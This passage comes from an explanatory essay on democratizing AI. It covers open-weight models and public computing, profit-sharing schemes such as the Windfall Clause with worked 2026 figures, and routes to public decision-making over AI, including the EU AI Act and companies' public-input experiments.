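The download is free, but the team has to pay for processor time, storage and electricity. It also has to collect and clean Wolof text, perhaps by transcribing radio programmes, and pay agronomists who speak the language to check the answers. Much of that checking has to be repeated whenever the team moves to a better model. People and text may well be scarcer than processors, just as small Wikipedias had the translation engine but too few editors.

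Larger models make the hardware problem much worse. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion weights, which would need about 1.6 terabytes of memory at two bytes each. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta says the model runs on two linked Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, so the weights must be compressed to fit. Although anyone can download the model, most universities will in practice have to rent access from a company that hosts it. Businesses, too, may need substantial computing resources and expertise to run open models at scale, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

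### BLOOM and shared supercomputers

The Dakar team starts from a model that someone else designed. BigScience, a project that Hugging Face coordinated and the French government funded, tried to share the design work too. Over about a year, more than 1,000 volunteers built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. They chose and documented both the data and the model, so they could argue for including their own languages before training began.

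BLOOM came out in July 2022 with 176 billion weights, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, released two years earlier. The volunteers trained it on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, using 384 A100 processors for about three and a half months. The organizers valued the computing time at roughly €3 million.

BigScience showed that a large, scattered group could build a model on the scale of a leading company's. Volunteers supplied much of the skill, but the project also needed a supercomputer that none of them could have provided. BLOOM itself needs about 350 gigabytes of memory to run at two bytes per weight. It was trained on 46 languages, but several African languages made up only a tiny part of the text, so being included didn't guarantee good results. ChatGPT appeared four months after BLOOM and drew far more attention. One-off projects like BigScience have no obvious way to pay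 for later models.

Governments have since tried to make computing power available more regularly. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, data and models. Companies including Nvidia and Microsoft donated some of these resources. The European Union is setting up "AI factories" around its public supercomputers for researchers and start-ups, and India's national AI programme rents processors to the same groups at subsidized prices.

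India took the idea to other governments at the AI Impact Summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, where "Democratizing AI Resources" was one of seven themes. The aim was to make resources, chiefly computing power, data and models, affordable to countries and researchers who can't buy their own. This is almost entirely democratization of development. It would help a Senegalese university train a model, but it wouldn't give Senegalese citizens a vote on what American or Chinese companies release.

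Public computing fills the gap that open weights leave, because a team with its own allocation can do the 480-gigabyte job as well as the smaller one. Seger and colleagues point out that scarce computing power also limits what malicious groups can build, so a public scheme should check who is applying and why, which is easy when the applicants are university linguists.

### Who keeps control

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that even very open AI does not change who holds power. They accept that openness lets people inspect, reuse and extend a model. But building a leading model takes vast amounts of data, human labour to prepare it, and computing power, and a few large companies control most of these resources. Two of these companies also created the standard programming tools, Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow, so outside developers learn to work in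 ways that suit those firms.

A company can profit from openness. Free tools attract developers, who get used to the company's methods, improve its software without pay, and may later become customers or employees. Industry analysts told the Columbia Journalism Review that Meta also gained from a model that other companies' clouds would host because, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, it had no cloud service through which to sell AI. A critic of Zuckerberg's manifesto, quoted by Chan and Ortutay (2026), supports open-source AI but thinks only Meta would benefit if everyone ended up using its designs.

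Hugging Face is a harder case for the critics because it has defined itself against the large technology companies. It began in 2016 with a chatbot for teenagers, published the models behind it, and became a platform where others could publish theirs. By early 2023 it hosted more than 100,000 models. But a community that shares its models freely can still depend on another company's computers, and in February 2023 Hugging Face made Amazon its main cloud provider. The deal lets users move easily from the platform to Amazon's paid machine-learning service. In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face.

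Some critics think wider access is not enough. They look back to the noncommercial internet providers of the 1990s, such as De Digitale Stad in Amsterdam, whose users were meant to help decide how the network ran as well as use it.

The Dakar team can use Muse Glimmer, though, whether Meta published it out of principle or to weaken its rivals. The criticism is strongest about who can build the next leading model, and much weaker about who can use and change the current one. The distribution of Muse Spark Open illustrates both points. People can get the weights through Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, so big technology companies are still heavily involved. But at least seven other providers sell access to the same model, so a customer who dislikes one provider's prices or rules can move to another, whereas the developer of a closed model sets the terms.

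The short lag between closed and open models also weakens the criticism. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In August 2026 The Straits Times reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash rivalled the top American systems. Meta's releases give a rough measure of the lag within one company. It launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026 and published an open-weight version about six months later, in October. Three days before that release, it had unveiled two newer models, Wonder and Wonder Full, and kept them closed, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026).

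A delay of three to six months hardly matters to a team translating farming advice, but it might matter in a contest. Zuckerberg writes that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", and that delaying American releases by a month could put the country's leadership at risk. If he is right, a six-month-old superintelligent lawyer is a poor match for a new one, so the courtroom in his example is less fair than he suggests.

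The leading open models also come from different companies than the critics had in mind. Chinese developers dominate the field, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed. No single firm or country therefore controls the supply of capable models, which is a large part of what Stability AI asked for in 2023. But the suppliers are still companies with a lot of money and computing power, and several of them could choose to stop publishing. Meta stopped in April 2026 before changing course in August. If they all stopped, the Dakar team could keep and improve its Wolof model but couldn't build its successor.

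## Democratization as shared profits

A Wolof model could help Senegalese farmers for years without bringing anyone in Senegal a share of what Meta earns from AI. People who want to democratize AI profits think the gains from AI should reach everyone, whoever builds or runs it, because companies train AI on the work of countless people and may then use it to replace many of them.

Seger and colleagues argue that generative AI unlocks economic value in training data that took people centuries to produce, and that sharing the profits acknowledges their labour. Forum posts, court records and old novels all help a model learn to write, and AI companies didn't ask or pay most of the people who wrote them.

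*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) argues that automation could shift income from workers to shareholders, because it raises the return on capital and a small part of the population owns most of the capital. It treats mass joblessness as possible, without claiming that it is probable. It also argues that a very small number of people shouldn't collect the whole reward from AI, because humanity at large will have lived with the dangers of developing it.

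These arguments favour different people, such as a novelist whose books helped train a model but who may keep her income, and a call-centre worker in Manila who may have contributed almost nothing but may lose his job. Paying everyone roughly addresses both cases. It is also practical because nobody can trace most of the contributions or knows yet whose jobs will go.

### Who pays and who decides

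| Mechanism | Source of the money | Who sets the amount | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from a company or its owners | The donor | The donor |
| Taxes and cash payments | Compulsory taxes | A legislature | A legislature |
| Public wealth fund | Returns on assets that a government owns | A legislature, within what the fund earns | A legislature, which may include every citizen |
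| Payments to creators | Licence fees and legal settlements | Negotiators or courts | Contracts and copyright law |
| Windfall Clause | A firm's profits above a set share of world output | The firm when it signs, then a formula | A "Distributor", a body set up to spend the money |

Philanthropy is quick because donors don't need anyone's permission. Seger and colleagues warn that it is also inconsistent and that badly managed giving can make inequality worse.

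Under taxation, the state collects the money and might pay it out as a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to every resident. Voters can change both the tax rate and the payment.

A public wealth fund owns shares or other assets on behalf of citizens. Alaska has run one on its oil money since the 1970s and pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend. The state legislature sets the amount, which was $1,000 in 2025. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues for using this approach to give more people a stake in AI, because if machines produce more and workers less, wealth will go mostly to whoever owns the machines.

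At present an AI fund would pay very little. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported a valuation of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI and a target of $1.4 trillion for Anthropic, which was about to list its shares. At those valuations, a 10% US government stake in both companies would be worth $265 billion. If the fund paid out 4% of that each year, each of about 340 million Americans would get $31 a year. Such a fund could substitute for wages only if AI companies grew to many times their present size.

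Creators get paid through licences and lawsuits. News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, licenses its content to OpenAI. Such a deal pays the publisher, and whether the journalists receive any of the money depends on their contracts.

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle Bartz v. Anthropic, a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That was about $3,000 a book, and about a third of the company's revenue for the year, based on the accounts in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). The judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the authors were compensated for piracy and have no claim on what the models earn later. The settlement is therefore not quite profit-sharing. Taking the money also doesn't mean that an author approves of the model's values.

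Licensing also does nothing for people who contributed a few thousand forum posts. Seger and colleagues doubt that a one-off licence fee is enough even for artists, since a model goes on producing value long after its training. They suggest that broader profit-sharing schemes may also be needed.

### The Windfall Clause at 2026 prices

The Windfall Clause is a contract that an AI firm would sign before it had any serious prospect of enormous profits. The firm promises to give away a rising share of its profits once they exceed a certain fraction of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues tie the thresholds to world output to cover profits that only a transformation of the economy could generate, and because a fixed dollar amount would become outdated.

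Their provisional schedule works like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates, so the 1% threshold is about $1.26 trillion.

| Profit as a share of world output | In 2026 dollars | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm owes |
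|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $126 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% |

For a yearly profit $P$ in the 20% bracket, with world output $W$, the firm owes:

$$0.01\,(0.01W - 0.001W) + 0.20\,(P - 0.01W)$$

A firm with a profit of $2 trillion would owe $11 billion on the middle bracket and $147 billion on the rest, about $159 billion in all, or 8% of its profit. A firm with a profit of $500 billion would owe less than $4 billion, so the obligation stays small until a company is larger than any in history.

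No AI developer is near these sums. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That is about 4% of the 1% threshold. The figure adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so it is partly a forecast. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion, or a little over 5% of the threshold. The two companies have also counted revenue differently in the past, as The Straits Times notes, so the comparison is rough.

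However, the clause applies only to profit, not revenue. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports third-quarter operating losses for both firms.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | Annual accounts in a US listing filing, which auditors must check |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | Same filing, but half-year figures are normally unaudited |
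| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | About $17 billion | $0.6 billion | Company's report, unaudited |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | Unnamed sources, unaudited |

Even if all their revenue were profit, the two companies together would earn about $118 billion a year, and neither would owe anything. If both had signed the clause years ago, it would have paid out nothing by now. This is consistent with its design, since O'Keefe and colleagues meant it for a future that may never come, but the clause offers no help to anyone who loses a job to AI this year.

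The contract would also have to define profit, and the choice of measure can change the result by more than $80 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Of that, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge that arose because investors valued the company more highly than before. Its operating loss was $693 million, and its own adjusted measure showed an operating profit of $1.6 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that firms would use strategic accounting to avoid their obligations.

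The threshold also depends on how world output is measured. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, the IMF's figure is $222.8 trillion, and the 1% threshold rises to $2.2 trillion.

A bigger weakness is that the clause counts each firm separately. If a single company made profits equal to 9% of world output, it would owe about $2 trillion. If ten companies each made 0.9%, the total profit would be the same, but they would owe only about $100 billion between them. The clause therefore does very little to share profits that are concentrated in a small group of firms rather than a single one.

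Firms might sign because the promise has a low expected cost when they make it. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounting at about 10% a year, they put the promise's expected cost today at $649 million, about 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015. (A flat 10% over 41 years gives nearly $1 billion, so they presumably used a slightly higher rate, but the expected cost is low either way.) The low expected cost also makes the promise easier to defend under American company law, which requires managers to act in the company's interest and has courts judge a decision by how it looked at the time.

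That argument was stronger in 2019 than it is now. Investors who value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion presumably see more than a 1% chance of vast profits, and a promise to share those profits gets more expensive as that chance goes up.

### Commitments and suggestions

OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. In 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones, and promised everything above the caps to its nonprofit. In a restructuring completed in October 2025, it removed the caps and gave the nonprofit ordinary shares instead. The nonprofit now gains from ordinary growth too, but it is no longer promised everything above the caps.

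The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds the largest amount of AI wealth intended for charitable purposes. At the end of 2025 it held OpenAI shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The shares were about 26% of the company. A 26% stake would be worth $325 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but the foundation's percentage has probably fallen since then because OpenAI has sold new shares.

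During 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million, or roughly a dollar for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. It had started the year with only $14 million and can't easily spend shares in an unlisted company, so the first year is a poor guide to later ones. US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which here would be more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't classed as private, so the rule doesn't apply. The foundation legally owns the shares, and its board decides how much anyone else gets. The foundation also controls the company, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports, so the two are not independent.

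OpenAI's other proposals would require government action. In April 2026 it published a policy paper that recommended a public wealth fund with a stake for every citizen, taxes on automated labour, and pilots of a four-day week. The Decoder reports that the paper also proposed higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, which are surprising requests from a company that hopes to go public. Altman called the paper a starting point, not a prescription, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). On its web page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites people to choose among them "through the democratic process". With the paper, OpenAI offered funding for research on the ideas, in grants of up to $100,000 and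 up to $1 million in credits for using its models.

By June the language was weaker. The public policy agenda OpenAI published that month lists "universal prosperity" among its principles and says the company will work with policymakers on a plan that "contemplates" public wealth funds, tax modernization and stronger safety nets. It doesn't specify a share of OpenAI's profits or a date, though it does make an explicit commitment elsewhere: "We commit to paying our own way on energy."

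Governments, not companies, should set taxes. But a company could bind itself to share profits before a government acts, by signing a windfall clause or by promising a fixed block of shares to any public fund that a legislature creates.

Governments have shown some interest in owning shares in companies. In August 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in exchange for grants it had already promised or awarded. It did so to support domestic manufacturing, and citizens get no dividend from the stake.

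Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 spread ownership in a more familiar way, since anyone with savings can now buy a claim on its profits. But these buyers get little power over the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the filing as leaving the founders in charge more or less indefinitely through a special class of share. People without savings, who would need the money most, can't buy in.

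### The generous owner

Suppose a landowner gives half her rents to the villagers every year. She decides how much to give and which families receive it, and she can stop whenever she likes. The villagers are much better off than they would be under a stingy landowner, but they have no more say than before and could lose the money if they displease her.

Acosta-Navas and colleagues argue that when AI companies promise to spread the benefits, somebody has to decide what counts as a social good, what distribution is fair and who distributes the benefits, and that only collective decision-making can settle those questions democratically. Kevin Scott has said it would be a failure if a few West Coast companies kept most of the value. His complaint is about distribution, and those companies could resolve it entirely by giving value away.

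The Windfall Clause is better than a gift, because a firm that has signed can't lawfully change its mind about the amount. But the firm still agrees to the formula at the start, and O'Keefe and colleagues say that whoever distributes the money should weigh developers' interests, so that developers feel comfortable signing. They also want legitimacy, but only in the sense that people should feel the money is being spent fairly.

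A tax passed by a legislature doesn't have this defect. People who think the rate is too low can vote for someone who will raise it, and they don't have to be grateful for the money. But the call-centre worker in Manila can't vote in US congressional elections and would probably get nothing from an American tax. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be preferable overall but count the clause's international reach as a main advantage. For the worker they are clearly right, since he has no vote under either arrangement but might get some money under the clause.

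Defenders of profit-sharing can reply that economic security is a condition of equal citizenship. Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* (1762) that no citizen should be rich enough to buy another, and none so poor that he has to sell himself. A tenant who is one missed payment from eviction will hesitate to criticize her landlord at a public meeting, and someone with two jobs may not get to the meeting at all. On this view, a cheque helps people take part in politics even though nobody votes on it. Spreading the profits would also leave less money in a few hands to spend on lobbyists.

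This is a good argument for sharing profits, but it supports a legal right to a share more than it supports charity. Money makes people secure enough to speak freely only if the payer can't cut it off when they do. A laid-off worker who lives on grants from an AI company's foundation may hesitate to campaign for breaking up the company, whereas a resident of Alaska can denounce the state government and still collect the dividend.

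This reply is also in some tension with one of the original motives for the Windfall Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that a financial buffer would help people through the loss of a job and reduce popular pressure for drastic responses to the new economy. It is reasonable to try to avoid the drastic responses that would be disastrous. But if a majority wants to tax AI companies heavily or take them into public ownership, it is entitled to press for that. A payment that dissuades it from doing so makes people more secure without giving them more control.

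## Democratization as public decision-making, and the case against it

A call-centre worker in Manila might one day get a cheque from an AI company, but he has no say in whether the company sells the software that replaces him. Supporters of democratic governance think that he and others whose lives AI changes should share in decisions about how companies build and release it, how employers and public bodies use it, and what the law requires.

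Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, compare this to the "right to the city", the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's idea that a city's residents should help shape it. They treat AI as part of society's infrastructure rather than a product that experts design and other people buy. *The participatory turn*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, argues that public services and workplaces shouldn't go through another vast reorganization without a legitimate mandate.

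The alternative is to leave the decisions to people who understand the technology. Ter-Minassian (2025) points out in *Democratizing AI Governance* that societies have usually governed new inventions this way. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) calls this approach "epistocratic", meaning rule by those who know, and sorts the arguments against it into two kinds. The instrumental arguments are that experts might serve the public badly or make inequality worse. The non-instrumental argument is that experts who impose their values on everyone else wrong them even if the results are good. If experts turn out to govern better than the public would, only the instrumental arguments fail.

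Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, develop a non-instrumental argument from the work of the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. For Young, people are dominated when others can set the conditions of their actions and they have no such power in return. A search engine largely determines what millions of people find, but they have no say over how it works, and most can't realistically do without one. Improving the search engine wouldn't give them a say, just as the villagers in the last section had no more say under a generous landowner than under a mean one.

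Wielinga and Buijsman also cite experiments on what people regard as fair. In one, by Lee and colleagues (2019), groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Being able to discuss and change the result made people think the algorithm was fairer, but having its rules explained did not. Yet 80% of the groups left the result as it was, which suggests that people value being heard even when it makes no difference to what they get. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that people may instead have tried the alternatives and found that the algorithm's answer was already the best. In either case, the experiment measured only acceptance, so it doesn't show whether people are entitled to a say.

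### Routes to a public decision

The most familiar way for the public to make decisions about AI is through legislatures and regulators. Voters elect a parliament, which passes laws that an agency enforces. Companies have to obey whether they agree or not, and voters can replace the legislators. But the process is slow, and people abroad, such as the worker in Manila, have no vote.

A second route brings interested parties, such as companies, unions, charities and academics, into one body. The European Union did this for its code of practice on general-purpose AI models, which it published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the drafts, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment on them. A body like this can draw on a lot of knowledge, but it favours organizations that can spare staff to read drafts, and it isn't always clear whom a charity or trade association represents.

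Open consultations let anyone comment. The White House received more than 10,000 comments when it asked the public about its AI plan in 2025. Consultations are cheap to run, but the people who respond already care about the issue, and officials are generally free to ignore the comments.

An assembly chosen by lot partly avoids the problem of self-selection. Organizers invite people at random, then balance those who accept by age, sex, region and so on. The members hear from experts, discuss the question over several days or weekends, and make recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and an appointed chair recommended in 2017 that the country relax its near-total ban on abortion. The government put the decision to a referendum the next year, and about two-thirds of voters approved the change.

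Small assemblies can easily miss small groups. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the population, the chance that a simple random draw of $n$ people includes none of its members is:

$$(1-p)^n$$

If an assembly of 100 is chosen at random, the chance that it includes no one from a group that makes up 1% of the population is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Organizers can reserve places for groups they know are relevant to the question. Wielinga and Buijsman want places reserved for groups that an AI system is likely to treat badly, since one blind member of an assembly on automated hiring may know something that the other 99 don't.

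### A law and a promise

Two arrangements from 2026 differ sharply in what they let public authorities do to an AI company.

The European Union's AI Act, which the elected European Parliament and the member states' governments passed in 2024, sets duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and tell a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, which had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, the maximum fine would be about $138 million. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on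 the market before August 2025.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

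The accord has some value because an outside auditor may find problems that a company's own staff missed, and an elected president can embarrass a company that breaks its word. But Congress didn't vote on the accord, and a signatory can drop its auditor without breaking any law.

The European arrangement gives the public much more power, though indirectly. Voters elect the European Parliament, which helps choose the Commission, whose officials decide which models to investigate. The Commission can also choose not to use its power to withdraw a model.

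### How much a company hands over

Companies have also set up their own public processes. *Democratic AI is Possible*, by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, offers a scale, the Democracy Levels, for judging how much power such processes have. The scale is modeled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars, where control passes in steps from the driver to the machine. In the Democracy Levels, control passes from a "unilateral authority", such as a company that can decide alone, to a democratic process. The paper illustrates each level with rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people.

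| Level | What the company transfers | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules |
| L1 | A chance to inform the decision | People make recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes |
| L2 | The drafting of the decision | People write the rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| L3 | The final decision | People write the rules, and the company can't veto them if they are feasible |
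| L4 | Control over when a decision happens | A set event, such as the launch of a new model, automatically starts a binding process |
| L5 | Control over the procedure itself | Democratic bodies that check one another decide when and how to reopen the rules |

One company can be at several levels at once. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, regularly makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at L4 for those decisions. Its broader policy advice isn't binding, so it is at L1 for policy. The board reaches L4 even though Meta didn't design it to represent the public, so a body's level alone doesn't show how democratic it is.

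The framework therefore has separate criteria for the quality of a process. Some cover whether the participants represent the people affected, understand the issue and have time to deliberate, whether they produce something specific enough to carry out, whether someone could manipulate them, and whether outsiders can follow what happened. Others concern the company, which may have no legal means of binding itself or may not have connected the process to the staff who would have to act on it. The rest concern the public, who need to know that the process exists, be willing to take part, and have watchdogs strong enough to complain if the company goes back on its word. A higher level is not always better, because binding a company to the decision of a badly informed panel could be worse than letting the panel advise.

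*Democratic AI is Possible* argues that the moral case for making a decision democratically is stronger when the decision affects outsiders, when they can't reasonably avoid its effects, and when those effects are big enough to justify the cost of consulting people. Its examples include the safety standards a powerful model must meet before release and large changes to a model that many people depend on emotionally, but it doesn't say which decisions should be democratic.

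The paper also argues against leaving all this to governments, because companies know more about their systems and can act faster than legislatures, and some governments are themselves undemocratic. This is a fair reason to want public processes inside companies as well as laws. The argument is less convincing about the upper levels, because a company that hands over a decision voluntarily can usually take it back, and the strongest barrier to that would be a law or an enforceable contract.

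Companies also choose which decisions to hand over. OpenAI could let an assembly make the final decision on how ChatGPT greets people, which would be L3, while keeping every decision about releasing new models at L0. The framework allows for this by rating each area separately, but a statement that a company has "reached L3" is incomplete without the area it applies to.

### Three company experiments

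Between 2023 and 2024 three leading AI companies tried out ways of asking the public about AI.

| | OpenAI, Democratic Inputs to AI | Anthropic, Collective Constitutional AI | Meta, Community Forum on generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants, which ran their own trials with members of the public | About 1,000 American adults, roughly representative of the country | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States |
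| Method | A grant of $100,000 for each team to build and test a way of gathering public views | Participants wrote rules for a chatbot on a website and voted on one another's | Briefing materials, small-group video discussions, questions to experts, and surveys before and after |
| Result | Prototypes and a new OpenAI team to build on them | A list of 75 principles, which Anthropic used to train a research model | Support for chatbots that remember past conversations or act like humans, provided users know |
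| Was the company bound? | No | No | No |
| Level | L0, or preparation for L1 | Arguably L1 | L1 |

The levels for Anthropic and Meta come from *Democratic AI is Possible*, which mentions OpenAI's grants without rating them. The grants seem to belong at the bottom of the scale because they were meant to test methods rather than settle a particular question. One team, for example, combined small-group discussion with AI summaries, and another worked out how to find statements that people on opposite sides of an issue would both support. When OpenAI announced the grants, it said it didn't intend the results to be binding, at least for the time being. In August 2025 OpenAI came closer to a real decision. It surveyed about 1,000 people on how its models should behave, compared their answers with its Model Spec, and changed some of the rules. This is still L1 because OpenAI chose which changes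 to accept.

Anthropic's experiment went furthest towards changing a model. Anthropic uses a set of written principles in training, which it calls a "constitution". The company and the Collective Intelligence Project invited people to propose principles on Polis, a website where participants vote on short statements but can't reply to them. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted them into two groups with different opinions, and Anthropic kept the statements that had wide support in both. It then merged duplicates and rewrote the statements as instructions for training.

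About half of the public's principles matched ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a model on each set of principles. The two performed equally well on language and math tests, and the public's model showed less social bias. So asking the public didn't make the model worse, though many people would expect it to.

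The process was weaker on deliberation. Participants cast fewer than 40 votes each on average and never discussed the statements with anyone. Requiring support from both groups also removed the questions on which people disagreed most, such as whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. People most need a fair way to decide those questions, because any answer will go against someone's view.

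Anthropic used only one of the 75 principles, about respecting disability rights, to train a model it released. *Democratic AI is Possible* observes that the exercise could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed its rules for editing and rejecting statements in advance, and L3 if it had promised to adopt the result. Either commitment would have bound Anthropic more closely to the participants' work without changing what they did.

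Meta's forum did better on deliberation. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it as a "deliberative poll", which compares people's opinions before and after they study a subject. Meta learns what people think once they have heard some arguments, which is probably a better guide than an ordinary survey. But Meta still chose the subject. Asking whether a chatbot may act like a human, with suitable warnings, assumes that Meta will offer the chatbot.

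None of the three experiments asked the public whether a company should build or release a more powerful model. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* argues that many people in AI want a version of democracy without the politics. That is a little harsh, since the organizers knew their experiments were early and imperfect. But it describes the choice of questions well, because politics includes deciding what to vote on, and the companies kept that decision for themselves.

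### Himmelreich's objections and the replies

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that it would be a mistake to involve more people more directly in more decisions about AI. He wants instead to make the executive and administrative bodies that already make collective decisions more democratic, and he says the question is "not so much whether AI should be democratized but how". His five objections therefore apply far more to new panels and participatory design projects than to the AI Act.

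He begins with what makes a decision need democratic approval. Democracy takes time and money, so there has to be a reason to use it. On his account, there is one when an institution coerces people, has a pervasive effect on their lives, or involves them in a scheme of social cooperation. A state does all three, but he argues that AI does none of them by itself. For example, software that scores benefit claimants for fraud can't stop anyone's payments, whereas the welfare office that uses it could already do so before buying it.

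Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, reply that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because hospitals, banks and courts now rely on it and nobody in a modern society can opt out. They also argue that the effects of software can't be separated from those of the institution using it. For example, whoever decides what counts as a "fair" fraud score also partly decides how the institution will treat different groups.

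The argument about opting out is too broad, because it also applies to spreadsheets. Nobody can opt out of a society that runs on them, yet very few people want a citizens' assembly to govern them. The argument about effects is stronger, and Wielinga and Buijsman give a better example of it in social media feeds. A welfare office existed before its software, but a social media feed needs an algorithm to choose what goes in it. If feeds have a pervasive effect on people's lives, so does the algorithm, which then meets one of Himmelreich's own conditions.

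He also considers new forms of participation redundant, since there are already parliaments, regulators and courts. Some Dutch cases suggest otherwise. Wielinga and Buijsman cite a study of municipalities, which found that civil servants often introduce algorithms without a decision by elected politicians. Journalists found that one such system, in Rotterdam, discriminated against young single mothers. Rotterdam had an elected council, but a council is little help if it never considers the matter.

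Even a law about AI leaves many things open. Wielinga and Buijsman imagine one that allows generative AI if its output is watermarked. A publisher could then replace its translators with AI as long as it watermarked the translations, but it would be odd to claim that the public had voted for this. A parliament does sometimes decide to leave a matter alone because it thinks employers and unions should settle it. But legislators can only decide this if they have thought about the question, and AI raises many that no legislator has considered.

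A related disagreement is over how detailed democratic control should be. Himmelreich would subject broad rules to democratic control and leave specific choices, such as what data to use in training, to developers and other experts. But details can determine who gets what. For example, a neighbourhood might share solar power and use AI to schedule the charging of its electric cars. One system might use the power very efficiently but fix everyone's charging times, while another might waste a little power but let people choose their times by paying more or less. The law may require only that the scheme be fair, which would leave the engineers to make a choice that matters a great deal to a nurse who works nights.

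The example shows that technical choices can be political, but not that the nurse should attend design meetings. A regulator could require such schemes to let people choose their charging times, the sort of solution Himmelreich prefers. For a single neighbourhood, though, a residents' meeting might well be quicker.

Himmelreich also argues that the worst-off will take part less because they lack time, money and useful contacts, so the process will favour everyone else. This is perhaps his most practical objection, and Wielinga and Buijsman accept much of it. They add a worry drawn from the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus about epistemic exploitation, in which one group systematically gains from another's knowledge and gives little back. For example, when an agency invites benefit claimants to advise on its software, the claimants may do a lot of unpaid work whose main effect is to help the agency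 run the software more smoothly.

They propose paying participants and asking them to govern rather than design, because deciding whether an agency may use a system takes less specialist work than improving it and is more likely to serve the participants' own ends. Some claimants are too ill to take part, so officials will have to find other ways to learn what these claimants need. Maas and Moreno Inglés would involve representatives of affected groups instead of everybody.

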